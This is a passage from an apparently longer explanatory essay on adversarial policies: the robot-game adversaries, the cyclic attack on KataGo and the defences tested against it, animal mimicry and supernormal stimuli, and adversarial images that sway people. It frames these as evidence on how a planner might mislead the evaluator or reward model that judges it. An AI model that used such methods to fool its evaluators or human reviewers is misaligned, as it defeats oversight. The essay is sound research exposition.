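The victims were simulated robots that play simple physical games in pairs. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victims had trained against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

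The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without touching it. This blocker won 86% of its games, while a normally trained one won 47%.

The runner's input includes the positions of the blocker's joints, so the blocker can change that input by moving its body. To test whether the adversarial blocker won this way, Gleave and colleagues replaced the joint positions with fixed values from a typical starting pose. The runner could no longer see the blocker's movements, and it won 99% of its games against the same adversary. But it did worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

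A humanoid lying on the floor is an unusual input for the runner, but unusual input alone was not enough to win in *You Shall Not Pass* or sumo wrestling. Gleave and colleagues tested an opponent that moved at random and one that exerted no force, and both won less than 1% of games in each. The random opponent rarely won even though it produced activity in the victims' networks that was almost as unusual as the adversary's. In a penalty shootout, the random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of the time, but a goalkeeper also wins whenever the kicker misses.

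The runner did worse with more information, which never happens on average to an ideal reasoner. The designer of an evaluator could similarly blind it to whatever the planner can manipulate. The blinded runner's results against the normal blocker suggest that the evaluator would then judge ordinary cases less well.

### Fewer postures and fewer joints

In the sumo game, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. The rule against falling over removed most of the strange postures and so weakened the attack on two of the three victims.

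Gleave and colleagues also compared humanoid wrestlers with four-legged ones called ants. The adversary controls 24 of the victim's input numbers through a humanoid's joints and 15 through an ant's. It won much less often as an ant, which they took as support for the idea that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of their input. The linear example with 100 controls also supports this idea. However, a four-legged wrestler is probably harder to topple whatever it sees. Hiding some of the humanoid's joints from the victim would have been a cleaner test.

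Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new blocker, trained against the retrained runner, then won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. Like the first, it lay on the ground, but it won by tripping the runner. The retraining seems to have removed the runner's confusion but left it vulnerable to physical obstruction.

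### A superhuman victim

The humanoids were not very good at their games, so they might have been vulnerable because they lacked skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked a much stronger victim, a Go-playing AI. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

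KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. Search is measured in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the look-ahead. Wang and colleagues estimate that with more than 128 visits per move, KataGo plays better than any human.

The adversary trained in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

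The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It left scattered stones in areas that KataGo seemed to control, and KataGo passed as if it had already won. Under the literal scoring rules that KataGo had trained with, those areas were worth nothing until KataGo removed the stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost every game.

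### The ring of stones

A new adversary, trained the same way against the patched program, found the cyclic attack. The adversary first places a small group of stones that looks certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join up into a ring. The adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. The adversary then fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

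In one game analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189. A person who had played for only a few months might have found the right move. For most of a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

The adversary also played on smaller boards, but it won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, where it had enough space to build the ring.

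Searching further ahead made KataGo harder to beat, as the table shows. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Even then, the adversary could partly compensate by setting deeper traps. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture with little search, and 8.4 moves before it with 10 million visits. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits, but it chose a losing move in all five.

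The adversary beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and was ranked at about novice level. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Its wins against KataGo must therefore come from a weakness particular to KataGo.

The results also put a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which is how much more often the best possible opponent would beat it than a perfect player would beat another perfect player. Two perfect players who took each colour equally often would each win half their games. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 47 percentage points. A failed attack would have shown much less, because a better one might exist.

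Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the cyclic attack from records of the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat almost anyone. The cyclic attack exploits a general weakness, but the adversary itself did less well against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, and those predictions were often wrong for these opponents.

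### Boards that the victim would not have reached

An attacker who sets a Go program's input directly can edit the board. Wang and colleagues contrast their method with concurrent work by Lan and colleagues (2022), who made KataGo play badly by adding two stones to a position when it used fewer than 50 visits. The added stones hardly changed who was winning, according to KataGo's estimate with 800 visits.

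KataGo's input includes the recent moves as well as the stones. In the edited history, KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move, which it might never do in a real game. An attacker who could force that move would also have easier ways to win, such as making KataGo resign. The cyclic attack involves no edits. KataGo chooses to place every stone in the ring, so the adversary has to find moves that lead KataGo to build it.

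### Three defences

After the attack became public, KataGo's developer added a small share of training games that started from positions with rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings.

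Each of the first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training. The researchers then trained new adversaries against all three defended programs.

| Defended program | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same program | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on more positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
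| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, with stones left open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | Cyclic, with a very small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but it cannot because a rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. KataGo makes this mistake although its network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids. More search largely protects against this attack because the mistake becomes visible within a few moves.

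The cyclic attacks in the table differ mainly in the size and shape of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against one version as easily as another, but KataGo did not carry over what it had learned from one to the next. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, suggests that rings are so rare when a program plays itself that it never learns to judge them well. On this account, each adversary finds one or two of the many resulting flaws and keeps exploiting them.

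The defences did make attacks harder. The attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They had not reached that point. The adversary that won 81% of games had used less than 5% as much training compute as the victim.

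### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed since those tests. The May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training transformers. An earlier release added an optional memory for blind spots. If someone analysing a game follows a line of play far enough for KataGo to find a good move it had missed, the program can use that discovery when the person steps back to an earlier position. This helps with analysis after a game, when somebody already suspects where the mistake is.

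KataGo has since released a transformer network, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. AI Sensei reports that the network misreads complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of cyclic attacks on it. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that changing the architecture will not stop these attacks by itself, though their transformer was weaker than KataGo's usual networks.

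The Korean journalist 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. This was not an adversarial attack of the same kind. In the second game he settled large areas early, which in effect made the board smaller, and then protected his lead. He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, both less than his head start.

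Pelrine had given KataGo nine stones and still won. The comparison is rough because the KataGo versions and playing conditions differed, but knowing one weakness seems to have helped far more than being the best player in the world.

### When a loss is not a mistake

Go and the humanoid games are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues deliberately chose such games because in other settings a failure does not prove that the victim made an error. On a road, for example, another driver can stop even a perfect driver from arriving.

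In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that take no direct part in the victim's task. They rewarded the bystanders for damage and delay to the victim, because an outsider usually cannot see the victim's own reward. The bystanders reduced victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving simulations. An adversary therefore doesn't have to be an opponent. But some of the losses may have come from obstruction that no driver could have overcome, which makes the results harder to interpret.

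The problem is worse when two agents share a goal, because an adversary can make its partner fail by refusing to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the adversary has one option that takes a point from both players whatever the victim does. An adversary whose only goal is to make the victim do badly will always pick it, and the victim learns nothing. The paper's method therefore allows only policies that would be the best response to some possible partner. This rules out pure sabotage, and the method still found flaws in trained agents.

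### From opponents to evaluators

The masked runner and the cyclic attack show that an agent limited to legal actions can find another agent's errors, even when the victim is very strong. It is less clear how far this applies to a planner and an evaluator. In both games, the victim's own actions helped the attack, since the runner made itself fall and KataGo built the ring that the adversary captured. An evaluator that only watches doesn't help in this way, so a planner has to produce the whole misleading scene itself. On the other hand, these victims had trained against opponents trying to beat them, while many evaluators have never faced anyone trying to fool them.

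KataGo is a planner that chooses moves using an evaluator, the part of its network that estimates the chance of winning. It moved towards positions that the evaluator badly overrated, though it needed an adversary to make those positions reachable.

Access to the victim also matters. The adversaries could play any number of games against the frozen victims, and the Go adversary could run KataGo's network on any position. A planner that trains on a reward model has similar access to its evaluator, but a planner whose work is reviewed by a person once a day does not.

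Finding the cyclic attack also took about 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, though an earlier version won 94% of games at 4,096 visits after about half as much. The adversary needed roughly a million games, which would have taken about 115 years if each had lasted an hour in the physical world.

Some searches take less effort. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that looks, without training an adversary, for situations in which an agent does badly, but an attacker would still have to bring those situations about. Once someone has found a weakness, using it also takes much less effort. Pelrine could learn the cyclic attack from the records of games that the adversary had already won, so he did not need a million games to use it.

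## What do mimicry, supernormal stimuli and illusions show?

A parent bird judges how much food its young need, and a male beetle judges whether an object is a female of its species. Both are evaluators that make mistakes, and other living things exploit such mistakes by purely physical means. A cuckoo chick can call, open its mouth and move its body, but it cannot directly set the signals in a warbler's optic nerve. The warblers still feed it after it has killed their own young.

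### Signals that beat the real thing

Herring gull chicks ask for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks models of gull heads and bills and counted the pecks. In 1950 he and his colleague Perdeck reported that a long, thin red rod with three white bands at its tip drew more pecks than a parent's bill. Biologists call this a supernormal stimulus, an artificial or exaggerated signal that draws a stronger response than the natural one. Hailman notes in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* that an extremely long, thin model bill also drew more pecks than a normal one.

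Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled the bill as a newly hatched chick sees it from below. Later experiments gave this idea little support. They did provide some evidence that chicks prefer food with the rod's features, so the rod may attract chicks partly because it looks like food.

The best-known result is that chicks prefer a red spot to spots of other colours. Tinbergen was right about this preference, but his original experiment did not demonstrate it, because the chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. His later accounts departed from those data, according to an abstract by the biologist Carel ten Cate that the blogger Machteld (2013) reproduces. *Tinbergen revisited*, a replication by ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), helped to confirm the preference. According to a news report reposted in Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, chicks again pecked more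 at black under the original procedure, but they tended to peck more at red when the researchers showed each colour equally often, which Tinbergen had never done.

His egg experiment is harder to assess because the example below describes only one bird's choice, which shows that such a preference can occur but not how common it is. *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* (Enquist, Arak and colleagues, 2002) reproduces his example of an oystercatcher, a wading bird, choosing which of three eggs to incubate. The smallest egg was the size of the bird's own, but the bird preferred a larger one.

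Supernormal stimuli can also arise by accident. Gwynne and Rentz (*Beetles on the Bottle*, 1983) observed males of an Australian jewel beetle trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, then placed four bottles on open ground. According to their account, quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and six males mounted the bottles in all. The males stayed until the researchers removed them, and one held on to a bottle while ants bit its genitals.

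Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the beetles responded to the colour of the glass and the light reflecting off small bumps on it. The four bottles were all of the same kind, so the effects of these two features can't be separated. The bottle's designers weren't trying to attract beetles, so this error arose without anyone searching for it. Later bottles were mostly darker and lacked the bumps, which presumably made them less attractive to the beetles. Fluorescent safety clothing has since attracted males of a related species.

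### Hidden preferences

An animal can come to prefer something it has never met through ordinary learning. Suppose it gets food for responding to a stimulus at position $r$ on some scale, such as the wavelength of a light, and gets nothing for responding at a lower position $u$. A simple model lets each experience influence the response to similar stimuli, so that the response to a stimulus at $x$ is

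$$R(x) = e^{-(x-r)^2/2s^2} - k\,e^{-(x-u)^2/2s^2}$$

Here $s$ sets how far the influence of an experience spreads, and $k$ sets how strongly the unrewarded experience counts. At $r$ the first term peaks, so its slope is zero. The second term, which lowers the response, is still shrinking as $x$ moves away from $u$. The response therefore keeps rising beyond $r$, and the animal responds most strongly to a stimulus that has never brought it food. Psychologists call this peak shift, and Enquist and colleagues give an example in pigeons trained on coloured lights.

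In 1993 Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist argued that recognition systems inevitably contain preferences of this kind. An animal sees a mate from many angles and distances, so it has to respond to a range of inputs. Evolution and learning shape its responses only to the inputs it meets, but its nervous system also determines how it would respond to all the others. It would probably respond to some of those more strongly than to a real mate. These preferences stay hidden until a mutation produces a signal that triggers one, and then that signal spreads.

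An animal can't avoid hidden preferences by storing a separate, correct response to every possible input, because no brain could hold that many responses. Enquist and colleagues point out that an eye with only 1,000 receptors, each either on or off, can register $2^{1000}$ different patterns. Estimates of the human brain's storage capacity range from $2^{33}$ to $2^{52}$ bits.

Arak and Enquist supported their argument with simulations of small neural networks. Critics replied that such simple networks may not respond to exaggerated signals as real animals do. In a 1994 follow-up, Enquist and Arak simulated networks that had to recognise a coloured pattern in different positions and orientations, and the patterns evolved to be symmetrical. They took this as a possible explanation for the symmetrical markings of many animals. Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial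 Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, found a problem with this simulation.

Bullock and Cliff reproduced the result, then allowed 16 orientations instead of the original four quarter turns. The patterns now evolved towards a single bold colour, and even patterns that started with mirror symmetry lost it. The networks still had preferences that a signal could exploit, but the form of the winning signal depended on the views it had to work from, as with printed attacks on classifiers.

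### One chick that gets the food of a brood

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other species, such as the reed warbler. The cuckoo chick throws out the hosts' eggs and young, and then needs as much food as a whole brood but has only one mouth to show. *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) reports that reed warbler parents combine the sight of their chicks' open mouths, or gapes, with the sound of their calls, which together indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone. A lone cuckoo shows too little gape, and gets as much food as a warbler brood only because its calls are exaggerated.

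In playback experiments, reed warbler parents brought more food to their own broods when they heard the calls of a cuckoo or a whole warbler brood, but not when they heard those of a single warbler chick. Despite the similar effect, Kilner and colleagues conclude that the cuckoo exploits sensory tendencies its hosts already have, and they do not describe it as a mimic of the brood's display.

Combining two signals gives parents limited protection against a cuckoo chick. Suppose parents add the two signals, and a brood of four scores 4 for its gapes and 4 for its calls. A cuckoo that scores 1 for its gape can match that total of 8 by scoring 7 for its calls. If the parents used only the weaker signal, the cuckoo would never score above 1, but they would underfeed a real brood whenever wind drowned out its calls or a leaf hid some of its mouths.

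A Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chick has only one mouth to beg with, and it compensates with a visual signal. *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005) describes how the chick displays a patch of coloured skin on its wing when the hosts bring food. *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda, 2005) reports that the patch is very similar in colour to the chick's own gape. Live Science's *Murder and Deceit* reports that the chicks got less food when the researchers painted the patches black. The hosts seem unable to tell the patches from open mouths in the fairly dark nest, even though the two do not look much alike. Poor viewing conditions therefore help this exploit, whereas they weakened many of the printed attacks on classifiers.

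Some orchids attract male bees or wasps by giving off chemicals like those that draw the males to females. A male lands on the flower, tries to mate with it and picks up pollen, which he carries to the next flower that deceives him. The early spider orchid, for example, produces a blend of waxy compounds that also occurs on females of a species of mining bee. A plant can make exactly the same molecule as an insect, whereas a printer can only approximate the colours in a file. If the proportions are also right, the male cannot tell the flower from a female by scent alone.

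### How selection finds a signal

The cuckoo and the orchid don't need to understand their victims. Cuckoo chicks vary slightly in how they call, and those whose calls bring more food are more likely to survive and pass on the genes involved. Each chick in effect tests one variant on a real host. This is trial and error without a gradient, like trying random rotations on an image classifier, except that each test takes a chick's whole life.

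Enquist and colleagues simulated the process as a game between an actor, such as a chick, and a reactor, such as its host. When the reactor puts in effort $x$, between 0 and 1, the actor gains $x$ and the reactor gains $x - x^2$. The reactor therefore does best at $x = 0.5$ and the actor at $x = 1$. Each actor has one of $n$ possible appearances, and each reactor inherits a separate response to every appearance. The simulation had 100 actors and 100 reactors, and 1% of each new generation carried a random mutation.

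With only one possible appearance, the best effort of 0.5 was a stable outcome. With two or more, the game never settled, and effort rose with the number of appearances. Selection can correct a reactor's responses only to appearances that actors are using. Responses to the others drift at random until an actor with a new appearance draws too much effort. Its descendants multiply and the reactors evolve a weaker response to that appearance, but their responses to other appearances have drifted in the meantime.

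The strongest available response tends to rise with the number of possible appearances. As a rough calculation, if responses to $n$ unused appearances were independent random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, the strongest would average $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.67 for two appearances and 0.91 for ten. Actors in the simulation typically missed the most effective appearance, so these figures are closer to upper limits than to predictions. Enlarging the set of possible appearances, which corresponds to a planner's reachable set, led to more manipulation in the simulation even though the reactors kept adapting.

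Giving the reactors a small neural network instead of a list of separate responses reduced manipulation but did not eliminate it. When the researchers stopped the reactors from evolving, the actors became better at manipulating them, and when they stopped the actors instead, the reactors evolved the best response. Reactors with more receptors in their artificial eyes were easier to manipulate on average, because a finer sensor can register more inputs that selection has never tested.

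Enquist and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Rice on fruit flies, whose males and females have conflicting interests because males benefit from mating more often than females do. Rice let the males evolve for 30 to 40 generations, while the females, like the frozen victims in the game experiments, could not evolve in response. The males became better at mating with females that had already mated, and females exposed to them died at a higher rate than females exposed to ordinary males.

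Some mimics also search within a single lifetime. The chick of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo can match the begging calls of either of two hosts. It has no host chicks to copy, because it evicts them soon after it hatches. When researchers moved cuckoo chicks between the nests of different hosts, the chicks changed their calls through experience. They probably keep the calls that bring food, which would make them much more like a planner learning from an evaluator's scores.

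### What holds mimics back

Producing a stronger signal can do more harm to the signaler. Dearborn (1998), who studied cowbirds raised by indigo buntings, suggested that bunting chicks in nests without a cowbird could also get more food by exaggerating their begging. The risk of attracting predators may explain why they don't, though he called for more research. In one version of the simulated game, Enquist and colleagues put a penalty of 0.1 on half of the appearances actors could use. Manipulation fell somewhat, but actors still often used the penalized appearances.

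A mimic's body also limits the signals it can produce. A cuckoo cannot grow three more mouths, but it can call louder, and the hawk-cuckoo can colour a patch of skin it already has. Evolution makes small changes to existing bodies, and a change that lowers survival now will usually disappear even if it would have led to a better signal later. A planner that predicts the results of its actions can accept a temporary loss, so it may reach signals that evolution would not.

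Victims defend themselves too. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes experiments showing that hosts evolved to reject foreign eggs and attack adult cuckoos, and that cuckoos evolved eggs that look like the hosts' own. Superb fairy-wrens are less likely to reject a cuckoo chick whose calls resemble those of their own young. Individuals can also learn, and male wasps that an orchid has fooled tend to avoid the place where they were fooled.

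Defences can also harm the defender, which helps exploits to persist. Suppose a host thinks a chick is a cuckoo with probability $p$. The host gains $b$ if it rejects a cuckoo and loses $c$ if it rejects its own chick. Rejection benefits the host on average only if $pb > (1-p)c$. When $p$ is 5%, $b$ has to be more than 19 times $c$. A host can therefore do better by feeding a chick it suspects, so the cuckoo's disguise does not have to be perfect.

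### Counting the failures

Cuckoos and orchids show that physical exploits exist and can last for many generations despite the victims' defences, but not how often an attempt succeeds, because people study the signals that worked. Brood parasites make up about 1% of bird species, but that figure counts only the species that survived. Chicks whose unusual calls or markings brought them no extra food left no record.

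Some signals that seemed likely to work have failed when tested. Many biologists had supposed that the common cuckoo's bright red gape was a supernormal stimulus. Nobel, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, reddened the mouths of nestlings of three host species, but adult robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave them no more food than the others. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, reopened the question because earlier experiments had not considered how birds see colour, and a red that looks right to a person may look different to a robin.

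An exploit that works on one victim can backfire on another. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes a playback experiment on barn swallows, which common cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The calls of cuckoo chicks did not make the swallows bring more food. Males brought less, and so did females when the calls came from cuckoos raised by the usual hosts. Cowbird chicks also sometimes fail to manipulate their hosts, and their begging can indicate how hungry they are.

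To estimate a success rate, researchers have to choose signals without knowing which will work, and count the failures as well as the successes. *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* takes this approach to harmless insects that look like wasps. The researchers printed artificial insects that varied in shape, colour, pattern and size between a fly that does not mimic wasps and a common wasp. They tested 31 combinations, including some that may never have evolved, on chicks that had learned to forage for mealworms.

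### The Ames room and the hollow face

People also misjudge real scenes. The American scientist Adelbert Ames designed a room that looks rectangular through a peephole, although one far corner is about twice as far away as the other. The floor, ceiling and windows are slanted to match. Two people of the same height standing in these corners look like a giant and a dwarf, and a person who walks from one corner to the other seems to grow or shrink.

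The room works because a single still eye registers the direction of each point but not its distance. A point at $(X, Y, Z)$, where $Z$ is its distance straight ahead, appears in the image at

$$\left(\frac{X}{Z}, \frac{Y}{Z}\right)$$

Multiplying $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ by the same number leaves this position unchanged. A builder can therefore start with an ordinary room and move each point along its line to the peephole, placing one corner farther away without changing the picture. People in the room keep their real size, so someone standing twice as far away looks half as tall.

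The illusion needs a fixed viewpoint because moving the eye sideways reveals distance. If the eye moves a small distance $b$, the direction of a point straight ahead at distance $Z$ changes by about $b/Z$ radians. Suppose a corner is 6 metres away but looks 3 metres away. Moving the eye 6 centimetres, roughly the distance between a person's eyes, shifts the corner's direction by about 0.6 degrees, whereas a corner 3 metres away would shift by about 1.1 degrees. The difference is about the width of the full moon. Opening the other eye provides the same information, so the viewer has to look through a peephole with one eye.

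Through the peephole, a well-built Ames room gives exactly the same picture as a rectangular room, so no evaluator could tell the two empty rooms apart from that picture alone. Viewers assume that the room is rectangular, and most keep assuming it even when this makes an adult look the size of a child. Like the hovering robot hand, the illusion depends on information missing from a single viewpoint, so adding a second viewpoint helps more than improving the evaluator.

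More viewpoints do not always prevent an illusion. From a couple of metres away, most people see the inside of a mask as an ordinary face that bulges outwards, even with both eyes open. If they walk past, the face seems to turn and follow them. Their eyes provide evidence that the surface is hollow, but their experience that faces bulge outwards outweighs it. From close up, the evidence of depth is stronger and the illusion usually disappears. An evaluator with two cameras could make the same mistake if its training gave it a strong enough expectation of what it would see.

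*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that no known visual illusion is an adversarial example. Attackers can make adversarial examples from almost any picture, while an illusion depends on a particular arrangement of shapes or viewing angle. A planner that wants to use the Ames illusion has to build a room, but if small changes to almost any scene could mislead people, it might find a misleading scene close to the one it started with.

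### Small image changes that sway people

Researchers have looked for such changes by altering pictures and showing them to people on screens. The researchers set the pixels directly, so these experiments test people against an input-space attacker.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used ten image classifiers as substitutes for a human brain, because they could not calculate gradients through a brain. They added a stage to the classifiers that blurs a picture towards its edges, as the eye does away from the centre of its gaze. They then changed the pixel values of photographs by up to 32, on the scale from 0 to 255, to make the classifiers choose a wrong label. Thirty-eight people sat at a fixed distance from a screen, saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two labels.

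For comparison, the participants also saw unaltered photographs and photographs with the same alteration added upside down. Flipping the alteration keeps its strength but means it no longer matches the picture. The table shows how many participants were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on each of the other two kinds.

| Choice | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the alteration flipped |
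|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another test, both labels were wrong. A participant might have to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane altered to look more like a dog. In all three groups, people chose the label that the alteration favoured more often than they would have by chance. With unlimited time, however, they generally saw what the original photograph showed. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that connections in the brain that need time to act may make people more robust. The other explanation they offer is that people may remain vulnerable to other pictures, which no one can find using these classifiers because they lack such connections.

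*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments that removed the time limit, with nearly 400 people in each. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side, such as an omelette, and chose the one that looked more like a named thing, such as a cat. The alterations were small, changing each pixel value by at most 2 to 16, but they shifted people's choices in the intended direction in every experiment.

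The shift in people's choices was small. In one experiment, with changes of at most 2, people chose the intended picture 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A neural network that was not used to design the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. In the formula that Christiano and colleagues used to train reward models, these rates correspond to score differences of about 0.08 and 1.76, so the effect on the network was about 22 times as large. People also made few mistakes when asked to name what a picture showed.

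A small bias can still matter if many people share it. If 1,000 people each independently have a 52% chance of choosing the intended picture, a majority will choose it about nine times in ten. Adding judges makes such a bias more likely to decide the vote.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* questions how much such experiments reveal. It found that people agreed only weakly with neural networks on adversarial images, and that the agreement depended on which images and answers the researchers offered. Some people seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. One experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues answers part of this objection, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on what the question asked for.

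*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much larger effects from alterations designed with networks trained to resist adversarial examples. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. At the strongest setting, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original picture. When the alteration was designed to make people see a particular animal, they chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on a very short glimpse.

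These alterations were small by only one measure. Gaziv and colleagues capped the square root of the sum of the squared changes at 30, across 150,528 pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for this kind of limit, spreading the maximum change evenly would shift each value by about 0.08, which is about 11 times the shift in the panda picture.

The alterations may also have changed what the pictures show. *L-WISE* (2024) used a similar method to make pictures easier for people to classify, and in one case the shape of an extra antelope appeared in the foreground. Someone who reports that antelope describes the altered picture correctly, although the animal was not in the original scene. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the judgement of people with unlimited time as correct. That standard would not work for changes that still fool people after a long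 look.

A network that resists attack does not necessarily see as people do. In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, alterations had to be about twice as strong to cause as many errors in people as in networks of the type that guided the alterations. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares networks with people on 1,008 images, each judged by ten participants, and argues that robustness and human-like judgement are separate properties.

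Recordings from monkeys suggest that brain cells are more sensitive to small changes in a picture than people's answers imply. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) found that small alterations could completely change which kinds of object a cell in the monkey's visual system responded to. Such alterations seemed to exist for any starting picture. But a monkey uses many cells together to recognise an object, so changing one cell's response need not make the monkey misidentify it.

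In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) controlled several recording sites at once. They recorded how a monkey's cells responded to ordinary pictures. Overnight they fitted a neural network to those responses and used it to design changes to pictures that people could barely see. They tested the altered pictures the next day. In one example, a site that normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second averaged 514 when they targeted it, while nearby sites changed little.

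The researchers' model predicted that adding one fixed alteration to any picture would have no effect on average, so they designed a new one for each picture. This would be a serious obstacle to a physical version, because a sticker adds the same pattern whatever else the eye sees. To imitate natural viewing, the researchers cut photographs of 12 scenes into eight views each and showed the views in quick succession. They could still produce the intended pattern of activity, but they had chosen the views in advance and prepared an alteration for each, whereas a person looking around a real scene decides where to look next.

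## Does physics limit a planner that searches imagined outcomes?

Many planners try out their actions in a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. By contrast, a cuckoo chick tries out its calls on a real host, and the Go adversaries practised against real copies of KataGo. The planner uses the world model to predict the outcomes of many plans, an evaluator scores the predictions, and the planner acts on the plan with the best score. The evaluator's input during this search comes from the world model, so an imagined robot arm can pass through a table unless the model has learned that arms can't.

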